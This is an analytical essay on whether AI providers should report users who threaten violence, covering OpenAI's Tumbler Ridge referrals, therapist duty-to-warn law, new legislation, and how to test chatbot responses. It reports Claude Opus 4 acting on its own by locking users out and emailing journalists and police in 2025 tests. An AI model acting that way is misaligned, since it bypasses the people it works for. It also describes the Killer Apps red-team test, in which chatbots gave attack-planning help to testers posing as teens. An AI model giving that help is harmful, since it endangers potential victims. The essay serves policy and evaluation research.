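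Victims' families then filed seven lawsuits in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September another 30 people, including teachers and students from the school, sued, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's government then sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

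OpenAI accepts that it flagged and banned the account, did not refer it to police, and missed a second one. The families allege that this was negligent, which is for a court to decide. The September motions described in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) mostly concern which court should hear the cases. OpenAI wants them heard in British Columbia, partly because they involve the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental-health care. The province's premier, David Eby, accuses OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

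Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Canadian police have said that officers had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have led officers to check for guns again, or it might only have led to one more visit.

OpenAI may have missed another chance to refer the account. O'Leary's letter says that the company had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago" and would refer the account under the new criteria. If those criteria were in use before the attack, reviewing recently banned accounts might have identified this one. A provider that lowers its threshold should review the cases that fell just below the old one.

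### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI describes a chain of decisions that runs roughly like this:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, search for signs that someone is planning violence.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange in context. The reviewer can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. In a small number of serious cases, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk against structured criteria.
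4. If the conversations show an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it usually tells no one else. The ban and the referral are separate decisions, so a reviewer can conclude that someone is dangerous enough to ban but not dangerous enough to report, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

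In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This makes sense for someone who is a danger only to themselves, but nearly half of the attackers in the FBI study had also been suicidal. A reviewer who finds suicidal messages therefore needs to check whether the user also has a grievance against someone else before deciding whom to tell.

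If a family has linked its accounts, OpenAI can alert parents about their teenager, but they can't read the conversations. Besides the alerts about accounts closed over violence, parents may get one if OpenAI's systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress. That alert contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe.

The alerts may not be reliable. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. They didn't test alerts about violence towards others, which might work better, but explicit talk of suicide should be among the easier things to detect.

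Alerting a teenager's parents can do more than a police visit if the parents own guns and lock them away that evening. But a violent or frightened parent may punish the teenager, and sometimes the parent is the target, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed her mother first. A reviewer should at least look for signs of conflict at home before deciding whom to tell.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would alert if the user seemed to need support. An alert is less of a betrayal when the user has chosen the recipient in advance. The furious neighbour might well have named his brother, who could ring him at midnight, but the ex-partner, who has spent weeks planning revenge, would probably name nobody.

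### The old threshold and the new one

OpenAI hasn't published its full criteria, but O'Leary's letter and the April policy show how they changed.

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look for | Credible and imminent planning | A credible and imminent risk of harm to others |
| If the user never mentions a target, means and timing | Referral unlikely | Referral possible |
| Outside experts | None mentioned in this case | Help with difficult cases |
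| The Tumbler Ridge account | Not referred | Would be referred, according to OpenAI |

The change from planning to risk matters because even attackers who threaten their target often don't mention their plan, according to the U.S. Secret Service's figures.

"Imminent" is harder to interpret. The attack came eight months after the ban, which isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI says it would now refer the account. Canada's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer about a plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court held that legal privilege can be set aside when there is a clear risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group, and the danger is imminent. But it took imminence to mean a sense of urgency, which could relate to some time in the future, and thought a threat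 made in a passing fit of anger would usually not be enough.

That reading would suit an AI provider too. It fits the ex-partner, whose plan is serious even if he hasn't set a date, better than the neighbour, who is shouting tonight and will probably be sorry tomorrow. But if the neighbour says he is at the other man's door with a knife, the threat is urgent on any reading.

A lower threshold would also catch people who wrote similar things to attackers but never hurt anyone, and because real attackers are so rare, there are probably many more of these people. OpenAI says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today, but that is easy to say now that the user is known to be a killer. A fair test would give reviewers a set of old cases with the outcomes hidden and count how many harmless users they would report.

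### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. It had 1.2 billion weekly users, so it made roughly one referral for every six million users over the three months.

The number is hard to judge because OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many involved a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how often the police found nothing to worry about. The same total could consist of 200 correct referrals, which would be impressive, or of 20 correct ones and 180 people who posed no threat, such as novelists, which would be a scandal.

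OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories in support. One concerns cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, Brazilian police arrested a farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

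The Brazilian case shows that a referral can cross borders and get a quick response. It doesn't yet show that OpenAI prevented a murder, since the man has denied the accusation. He left custody on 13 August, so he must have been arrested around 20 June, which means this referral wasn't one of the 200. To address the lawyer's complaint, a provider should give the police both sides of the conversation, because a sentence about killing someone can read very differently if ChatGPT had just suggested a crime story.

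The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could fill some of these gaps. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police later judged unfounded, which OpenAI would have to get from the police.

### What other providers may disclose

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable count. Its privacy policy says when it may share users' data, and the wording became broader on 8 July 2026. The old policy allowed disclosure if Anthropic determined it was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. The new one names law enforcement and requires only a good-faith belief that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property.

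Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes this part of the change as added clarity about when the company may share data. The change also loosens the policy, at least on paper, since a good-faith belief can be wrong and harm to property wasn't in the old safety clause. The new terms apply to personal accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to accounts that businesses provide for their staff, so an employee and a private customer who type the same threat may come under different rules.

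Other large companies reserve similar powers. Under its policy on government requests, Google may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that this could prevent someone's death or serious physical harm. Meta says it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

All of these terms permit disclosure without promising it. A user who reads Anthropic's policy learns that the company could report a threat, but not which threats it would report, who would decide, or whether anyone would tell the user afterwards. OpenAI's account of its own chain is vague in places but more informative.

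### The therapist's duty to protect

Psychotherapists have faced this decision for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman who had rejected him. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar stopped seeing the psychologist, and two months later he killed Tarasoff.

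Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Many other states later adopted a similar duty, while some only allowed therapists to break confidentiality.

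In *Tarasoff*, which people sometimes cite as an argument for calling the police, the police already knew about the threat, but nobody had warned the woman herself. OpenAI's escalation process can involve reviewers, parents, trusted contacts and police, but not the potential victim. A provider may have good reasons not to contact her directly, since it might know only her first name, and a frightening email from a technology company could look like a hoax. Police can find her more easily, so a referral should identify her as far as possible and ask them to contact both her and the user.

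In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws obliging therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. He compared homicide rates before and after American states adopted rules on such warnings, which they did at different times and in different forms. He suggested that some patients stopped confiding in therapists or avoided them altogether, and that some therapists avoided dangerous patients.

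An increase that large is hard to believe. The sociologist Jeffrey Swanson estimates that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because therapists also see many people without a serious mental illness. But if one homicide in 20 was committed by somebody who might have confided in a therapist, the laws would have had to double the number of those homicides to raise the total by 5%.

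The design has weaknesses too. Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade was pushing up homicide much more in some places than in others, so a comparison of states can easily confuse the effect of the rules with the effect of crack. The design also assumes that therapists followed their own state's law. A 1984 survey by Givelber, Bowers and Blitch found that many therapists outside California already believed *Tarasoff* applied to them, so a new law in their state may have changed very little.

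Smaller studies of what happens in treatment are less alarming. In 1996, Binder and McNiel asked 46 trainee psychiatrists about warnings they had given. Nearly half had given at least one, and they mostly reported that telling the patient had done little harm to the relationship and had sometimes helped it. These were the doctors' own impressions, which couldn't include patients who never came back or never came at all.

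An assistant's provider is in a weaker position than a therapist. A reviewer at OpenAI, for example, has only a transcript, whereas a therapist has met the patient, can arrange to see him the next day and may be able to get him into hospital.

### Who would stop talking

Many people tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell a friend, partly because no human seems to be listening. Sam Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have something like the legal protection of conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but both protections have exceptions for danger to others.

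Surveillance can change behaviour even among people with nothing to hide. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Very few of those readers can have been terrorists. Similarly, news of a police visit could stop a mother from mentioning her intrusive thoughts to ChatGPT.

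If reporting makes people keep quiet, the harm depends on how much good talking to the assistant would have done. Suppose that 100 people who intend to hurt someone would tell an assistant about it, and that the assistant can dissuade 10 of them. The provider then starts reporting the other 90, and the police stop 18 of those. If everybody still talks, 28 people are dissuaded or stopped instead of 10. About 64 of the 100 would have to keep quiet before reporting did more harm than good.

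Under different assumptions, far fewer silent users would cancel the gain from reporting. If the assistant could dissuade 30 of the 100 users by itself and the police stopped only a tenth of the remaining 70, reporting would raise the total stopped from 30 to 37, and 19 silent users would cancel that gain. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how often an assistant talks people out of violence.

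Fear of being reported probably wouldn't silence everyone equally. The neighbour isn't thinking about OpenAI's referral policy when he types at midnight. The ex-partner has had time to think about it, so he may already be keeping his plans to himself. The people most likely to go quiet are those in between, who are worried about what they might do and half want somebody to stop them. They are also the people conversation is most likely to help.

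A provider can reduce the damage by stating exactly what it reports. A worried user could take "We may share your data to prevent harm" to mean anything. It would be better to tell users that violent thoughts, jokes and fiction don't lead to a report, that a person reads the conversation before anyone calls the police, and that the company reports only what looks like a serious intention to hurt somebody. Therapists routinely explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session. An assistant could do so in a sentence or two when a user first brings up violence, and then continue the conversation.

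### When the police arrive

A wrong referral can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, Google closed his account, and the police investigated him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account and he lost years of emails and photographs, the New York Times reported in 2022. A violent message is usually more ambiguous than the apparently illegal image that Google reported.

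Some police visits end in death. About one in five people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database. A person who has been writing about violence and death may be showing such signs when an armed officer arrives, and the officer has just heard that the person may be dangerous.

The burden would also fall unequally. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as those by other people. Newer models may do better, but a provider has to check. Black Americans are also more than twice as likely as white Americans to be killed by police, so the same mistaken report is more dangerous for them. In some countries, a report to the police could put a dissident in prison for an angry remark about a minister. A global company therefore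 can't have a single rule for whom it contacts.

Police may also fail to act on a report. On 5 January 2018 a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz told the FBI's public tip line about his guns, his wish to kill people and her fear that he would shoot up a school. The FBI never passed the call to its Miami office. Less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

More reports can make this problem worse. In the United States, online companies have to report sexual images of children to a national clearing house, and OpenAI sent it about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police were struggling to tell the urgent reports from the rest, partly because many contained too little information. If OpenAI referred violent users at a similar rate, a report like the one about Cruz would be easy to miss.

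Supporters of reporting can fairly reply that most of these objections are arguments for reporting carefully. A provider can send fewer, more detailed reports to a named officer who understands AI transcripts, and can state how uncertain it is. OpenAI's promise of a direct contact with Canadian police is a step in that direction. If the danger isn't immediate and there is a local crisis team, the provider can ask for that team to respond. It can also mention if the user seems suicidal, so that officers don't arrive expecting only a criminal.

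Privacy is the weakest objection once there is a serious threat to someone's life, because the woman's claim to safety outweighs her ex-partner's claim to keep his plans to hurt her secret. It is a much stronger objection to the scanning and review that come before a referral. To find 15 cases a week, OpenAI has to scan the conversations of more than a billion people, and its reviewers must read many that turn out to be harmless. Limits on who can read these conversations and how long the company keeps them therefore protect far more people than limits on referrals.

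### Should the assistant make the call itself?

In an emergency, a human reviewer may be too slow. If the neighbour writes that he is standing outside the other man's door with a knife, an assistant that could contact the police directly might save several minutes.

But a model would make more mistakes than a careful reviewer, and would make them immediately. It can't tell that a message comes from a novelist's draft. Someone could also get armed police sent to an enemy's house by posing as the enemy and pretending to be dangerous. A woman who writes that her husband has threatened her needs a say in whether the police are called, because a police car outside could put her in more danger.

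Models have already acted alone in some tests. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take the initiative. Claude sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. The tests were artificial, with unusual instructions, and the wrongdoing was mostly corporate, such as falsified drug trials. A model could still misjudge a real person, even if it correctly identified fraud in a test.

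OpenAI and Anthropic have both decided against letting their assistants report users on their own initiative. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to raise an imminent danger with the user and suggest emergency services, but not to take direct action on its own, partly because of the risk of "unchecked AI vigilantism". Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option" for now. Anthropic accepts that Claude may sometimes do less than a conscientious professional would as a result. Its reasons are that it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough, that mistakes could be serious, and that society has no established way to deal with reports from an AI.

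The word "unauthorized" allows for some reporting. Under the constitution, someone with the authority to do so can give Claude a channel for reporting a particular kind of concern. For example, a school might set up an assistant that alerts a counsellor when a pupil talks about killing someone, and tell pupils and parents about these alerts. The counsellor would then decide whether to involve anyone else.

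The same arrangement could solve most of the problem of speed. A model can mark a conversation as urgent so that a reviewer sees it within a minute or two, if the company has someone on duty. Meanwhile, the assistant can keep the neighbour talking, which would be harder if he had just learned that it had called the police.

### Laws on reporting

Few laws deal directly with a user who tells an assistant that they want to hurt somebody else.

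| Place | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill C-34, still before Parliament | Would make chatbots direct violent or suicidal users to a human crisis service, and make companies tell a regulator about police referrals |
| California | SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicide and self-harm |
| New York | Companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025 | Has a similar requirement for suicide and self-harm |
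| United States | Stored Communications Act | Lets the providers it covers disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury |
| European Union | Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Makes hosting services report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety |

The European rule is the closest to a duty to report. It applies when a hosting service, which stores material for its users, learns of information suggesting that such a crime has happened or is likely to happen. How far it covers private conversations with an assistant is unsettled. American federal law mostly permits reporting rather than requiring it. Existing Canadian privacy law also lets a company disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so it didn't prevent OpenAI from reporting a user it considered an imminent danger.

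Canada's bill came after the Tumbler Ridge attack, which the minister responsible, Marc Miller, mentioned when he defended the bill in committee. The text could still change, because the committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

As it stands, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) doesn't require anyone to call the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that is currently open and staffed by humans. Companies must also tell a new regulator their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", how many notifications they made and which agencies they notified. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

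The crisis rule depends on what the user expresses and doesn't require the threat to be credible. Taken literally, it would interrupt someone who jokes that he could murder his brother for eating the last of the cake. The consequence is mild, and a human on the line can quickly clear up the misunderstanding. The rule might work well for the neighbour if the chatbot can keep talking to him until he reaches somebody, but badly if the interruption leaves him alone with a phone number. The bill doesn't specify whether the chatbot can continue the conversation.

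Ministers could use regulations to add measures for such emergencies, possibly including a duty to notify the police. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

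Some critics think it already goes too far. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that people will censor themselves and that a "crisis intervention service" might turn out to be the police. The worry about self-censorship is reasonable, but the one about the police rests on a slight misreading of the rule, because the chatbot would point the user towards the service and wouldn't send it the conversation.

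The bill's penalties could still push companies towards reporting too much. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts them at up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with criminal fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the worst offences. They would apply to breaches of the bill's own duties, which don't include calling the police. But if Canada or another country did create such a duty, a company could be fined heavily for missing an attacker and lose almost nothing by sending the police to a harmless novelist. A law that requires reports would therefore need to penalise careless ones too.

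## Testing whether a response works

Canada's bill would make a chatbot interrupt anyone who talks about killing someone, but nobody knows whether the interruption would prevent any violence. Nor does anyone know whether most other responses to users who want to cause harm would prevent it. Testers can easily count refusals, but it is much harder to find out whether those refusals make anyone safer.

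### Ten chatbots and 18 scripts

The best-known test of how chatbots respond to would-be attackers is *Killer Apps* (March 2026), by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that investigates online harms. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

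Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a test in which each script had four messages. The first two hinted at violence, for example by asking how to make bullies sorry and then about famous school shooters. The other two asked for practical help, such as a map of a school. The researchers ran every script twice, which gave 72 scored responses for each chatbot and 720 in all.

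Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time. Perplexity helped in every response, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Snapchat's My AI (54%) and Anthropic's Claude (68%) refused more than half the time. Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven responses.

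The 12% average for discouragement comes mostly from Claude, which discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, or about 55 of 72. The other nine chatbots did so in roughly 30 responses combined, or about 5% of theirs. Claude also discouraged users more often than it refused them, so at least six of its responses must have discouraged the user without refusing outright. My AI's refusals were short and didn't discourage the user.

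MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026) reports on a test that scored a chatbot as having "assisted" if it supplied actionable information, for example about weapons, places to buy them or locations to target. This scoring was crude because a map of a school counted as much as detailed advice on weapons, although anyone can find the map with a search engine.

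The test also had no harmless users in it, so a chatbot that refused everybody would have earned a perfect score. When a tester asked where to buy a gun, My AI replied that it was a harmless AI assistant and couldn't provide information about buying guns. It might have told a hunter the same. Claude's reply to another script listed the user's earlier questions and called the pattern worrying, which is better evidence that it was responding to intent.

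The scripts were also short, and the testers sent the same messages whatever the chatbot said. Real users argue, change the subject or say they were joking, and some keep going for a long time. A 16-year-old in Finland allegedly spent months using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025.

With only 72 responses each, Claude's lead over My AI could be chance, but the gap between those two and Perplexity is too large to be chance. If a product helps every time despite hints this obvious, the hints aren't affecting its responses.

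OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Google said the researchers had used an older model that no longer powers Gemini. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers.

All ten results are a year old, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. CCDH had earlier asked ChatGPT for advice on subjects such as self-harm and getting drunk, again posing as 13-year-olds. When it repeated the questions after the launch of GPT-5, the share of harmful answers rose from 43% to 53%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). At that meeting, in May 2026, CCDH said it would test new models as they appeared, but it didn't announce a repeat of *Killer Apps*. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog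 Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that a US government watchdog got information for hypothetical attacks from four chatbots despite initial refusals, but that separate test can't show whether any of the ten had improved.

### Clinical tests

Clinicians have helped build tests that judge the quality of a reply as well as whether the assistant refuses. Most of these tests are about suicide.

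*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2025) covers six kinds of mental-health crisis, including violent thoughts, and rates replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. Such a scale can distinguish a curt refusal from a reply that asks whether anyone is in danger, but it rates replies individually, so it can't measure what happens later in a conversation.

VERA-MH, a test from the mental-health company Spring Health, uses whole conversations. One AI model plays a person in distress and another judges how the chatbot responds. Its designers began with suicide risk and left out harm to others. A 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, which asked three chatbots 30 questions, 100 times each, also covered only suicide. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, includes medical emergencies but has no theme for violence towards other people.

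A good score on suicide tests doesn't show that an assistant will handle violence well. Sympathy is nearly always right for someone who wants to die, but someone who wants to hurt his ex-partner may take it as agreement. Clinical tests also tend to assume that the person is suffering, but a harasser isn't. OpenAI scores harm to others separately in its internal tests, but outsiders can't repeat them.

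### What a refusal rate leaves out

Refusal tests don't measure any of the four conditions that must hold for a refusal to prevent harm: the user intends harm, the answer would help them cause it, no other tool supplies the answer, and the user doesn't go ahead without it.

Suppose 1,000 people with real plans for an attack ask an assistant for help. The old version refuses 500 of them and a new version refuses 900. If 70% of the additional 400 get the same help elsewhere, 120 go without. If one in 20 of those could have carried out an attack only with that help, the new version prevents six attacks. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a very large rise in refusals can produce only a small fall in violence.

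The change could even cause harm. Perhaps the old version, while answering those 400 people, talked eight of them out of their plans, and the new version ends the conversation too soon to do that. The refusal rate would still rise by 40 percentage points, even though there would be two more attacks.

### Measuring what a model adds

A better test would measure uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose experiments with three conditions. In one, people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In another, the AI attempts it alone. In the last, people attempt it with the AI's help. Their main measure is a ratio:

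U = performance with the AI ÷ performance without it

A U of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with it as without it. If nobody could do the task without the AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

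They also list nine earlier evaluations, all about biological or chemical weapons or hacking. Many compared small groups, in one case of only eight people. The researchers reported ratios from 0.94 to 2.5. None of the evaluations covered stalking, harassment or an attack on a particular person, which most of the invented users would attempt.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit a real offence, so they need a safe task that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating both tasks on features such as the expertise required, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They haven't yet shown that this works. Their example uses made-up values, and their similarity formula needs correcting, because doubling all its weights would halve the score.

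Researchers could study the ex-partner's friendly message safely and fairly easily. Volunteers could read about an invented quarrel and write to an invented woman who has stopped replying, asking her to meet. Other volunteers, who have agreed to play her, would read the messages and say whether they would go. The researchers would keep the most successful messages private.

To test a response, the researchers need two versions of the assistant. Each session would begin with the same statement that the writer wants the recipient to suffer. Suppose 10% of readers would agree to meet after reading messages that people wrote alone, 30% after messages written with the current assistant, and 12% after messages written with a version that declines to help. U, the assisted rate divided by the unassisted rate, falls from 3 to 1.2, so declining removes most of the uplift.

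The ratio U should be reported with absolute figures. An assistant that raises success from 1% to 5% has a U of 5, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a U of only 2 but produces ten times as many additional successes.

Volunteers also have no grudge. A man who has thought about his ex-partner for weeks knows what she likes to hear, and might write a better message without help than a volunteer would. The ratio measures only ability, so it would not capture any encouragement from the assistant.

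### A testing procedure

Most changes to an assistant will never get a trial with human volunteers, so a provider also needs something it can run on every new model. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Describe simulated users of each kind, including what they want, what they will admit and what could change their minds.
2. Give each one a harmless look-alike who opens with nearly the same words.
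3. Have a separate model play both parts in long conversations, some of them spread over several days.
4. Score help given, discouragement, escalation and wrongful suspicion separately.
5. Have people check a sample of the scores without knowing which version of the assistant they are reading.

The look-alikes take the most care. They should differ from the harm-seeking users in their circumstances and hardly at all in their vocabulary.

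| Simulated user | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|
| The scammer, who wants a script for phoning pensioners | A bank trainer preparing a class on fraud |
| The neighbour, who says he will break the man's jaw | A man who types the same threat in bed, with no intention of getting up |
| The ex-partner, who wants a friendly message | A father, also bitterly divorced, arranging a school pick-up |
| The harasser, who asks what would upset a stranger most | A novelist writing a bully |
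| The teenager, who admires a killer | A pupil with an essay due on the same massacre |

The assistant can't distinguish the two neighbours by their first message, and the testers shouldn't expect it to. They can check whether the assistant asks a question that would tell the two apart. If it still can't distinguish them, it has to treat both alike, and the testers should check whether the harmless one still gets something useful.

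Tests need to include long conversations because a model's behaviour can drift. Dukić and colleagues recommend safety tests on longer, escalating conversations. Testers could score the same conversation after 4, 40 and 200 messages, then have the user return two days later with an ordinary request. The simulated users must also be stubborn. A model playing the ex-partner may be too agreeable and calm down at the first kind word, so the tester has to decide beforehand what would calm the character down.

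Each score needs its own definition:

| Score | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Help given | How much closer the replies brought the user to the stated aim than a web search would have |
| Discouragement | Whether the assistant tried to change the user's mind, honestly and without repeating itself |
| Escalation | Whether it flagged the case or gave an emergency number when the facts called for it |
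| Wrongful suspicion | Whether it accused, refused or flagged the harmless look-alike |

A single combined score would hide failures, because a reply could earn partial credit for cautious wording while still giving harmful help. In the ten-chatbot test, Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

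Separate scores also show how many more harmless users a stricter assistant refuses. Suppose one version refuses 95% of dangerous users and 60% of the harmless users who resemble them, while another refuses 85% and 5%. In the rough calculation for ChatGPT, about 12 harmless people remained under suspicion for every dangerous one. At that ratio, for every 100 dangerous users and 1,200 harmless ones, the stricter version refuses ten more of the dangerous users and 660 more of the harmless ones. That might be justified when the request is for a weapon, but probably not when it is for a friendly message.

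The provider should keep some test scripts secret from the people who train the model, or it will measure how well the model has learned the test. Even then, a model that recognises a simulated user may behave better than it would with a real one. Comparing the test results with reviewers' readings of real flagged conversations would help reveal this.

### How many people a trial needs

Simulations show how an assistant responds, but finding out what users do next requires a trial with real users. The provider would randomly give some users the current response and others the new one, then compare the two groups.

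The size of such a trial depends on two conventions. At 5% significance, a response that makes no difference has a 5% chance of appearing to make one. At 80% power, a real effect of the expected size has an 80% chance of showing up. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

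Suppose half of the users whom an assistant refuses make another harmful request within a week, and the provider hopes a new response will reduce this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the two-sided 5% significance level, a trial needs about 385 people in each group. This is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1², where 7.85 is the standard multiplier for that power and significance level, 0.25 and 0.24 are the variances of the outcome in the two groups, and 0.1 is the difference between the two rates. Detecting the same proportional reduction in a rarer outcome takes far more people.

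| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Another harmful request | 50% to 40% | 385 |
| Another harmful request | 50% to 45% | About 1,560 |
| Something that befalls 1 in 10,000 | Falls by half | About 470,000 |
| Something that befalls 1 in 10,000 | Falls by a tenth | About 15 million |
| Something that befalls 1 in a million | Falls by half | About 47 million |

ChatGPT has enough users to fill the groups in any row of this table, but OpenAI would have more trouble finding out which users had hurt somebody. With 470,000 people in each group, the result would depend on about 47 violent incidents in one group and 24 in the other, so a dozen missing cases could change the conclusion. Police never hear about many assaults, and a provider rarely learns about the ones they record.

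Vaccaro and colleagues would set statistical power at 95% or more for studies of uplift, because failing to notice a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would raise the required sample size from 385 to about 637. They also point out that a non-significant result doesn't establish that a model is safe. To establish that, researchers must decide in advance how large an effect they could tolerate, then show that the true effect is smaller.

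Running a few scripts many times is an inexpensive way to reach 385 simulated conversations, but it provides less information than 385 independent conversations because replies to the same script tend to resemble each other. If those replies correlate at 0.3, ten runs of each of 143 scripts (1,430 conversations) provide only about as much information as 385 independent conversations.

### What can stand in for violence

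Violence is too rare for a trial to measure directly, so the trial has to measure a more common outcome and assume that the two rise and fall together. A similar assumption failed in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo, even though the drugs did steady their heartbeats.

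An outcome is a defensible proxy for violence if it measures a step that a person would probably take toward hurting someone, and if it can't easily improve while the danger stays the same. Few outcomes fully meet both conditions.

| Stand-in | What it has going for it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Another harmful request within a week | It is behaviour, and common enough to count | The user may have switched products or become more guarded |
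| Contacting a crisis line | It takes some effort | Those who call may be the least dangerous |
| Anger and intention in a survey the next day | It suits the neighbour, whose intention may have faded | The ex-partner can lie or ignore it |
| Violence reported by partners of men in treatment | It is very close to the real outcome | Samples are small, and answering could put a partner at risk |

Repeated requests are the most practical outcome to measure, provided that the trial also counts people who stop using the assistant. If a new response cuts the share of users who repeat a request by ten percentage points but raises the share who leave by the same amount, those who left may just be making their requests elsewhere. Researchers could survey users who agree to a follow-up and ask whether they tried another chatbot.

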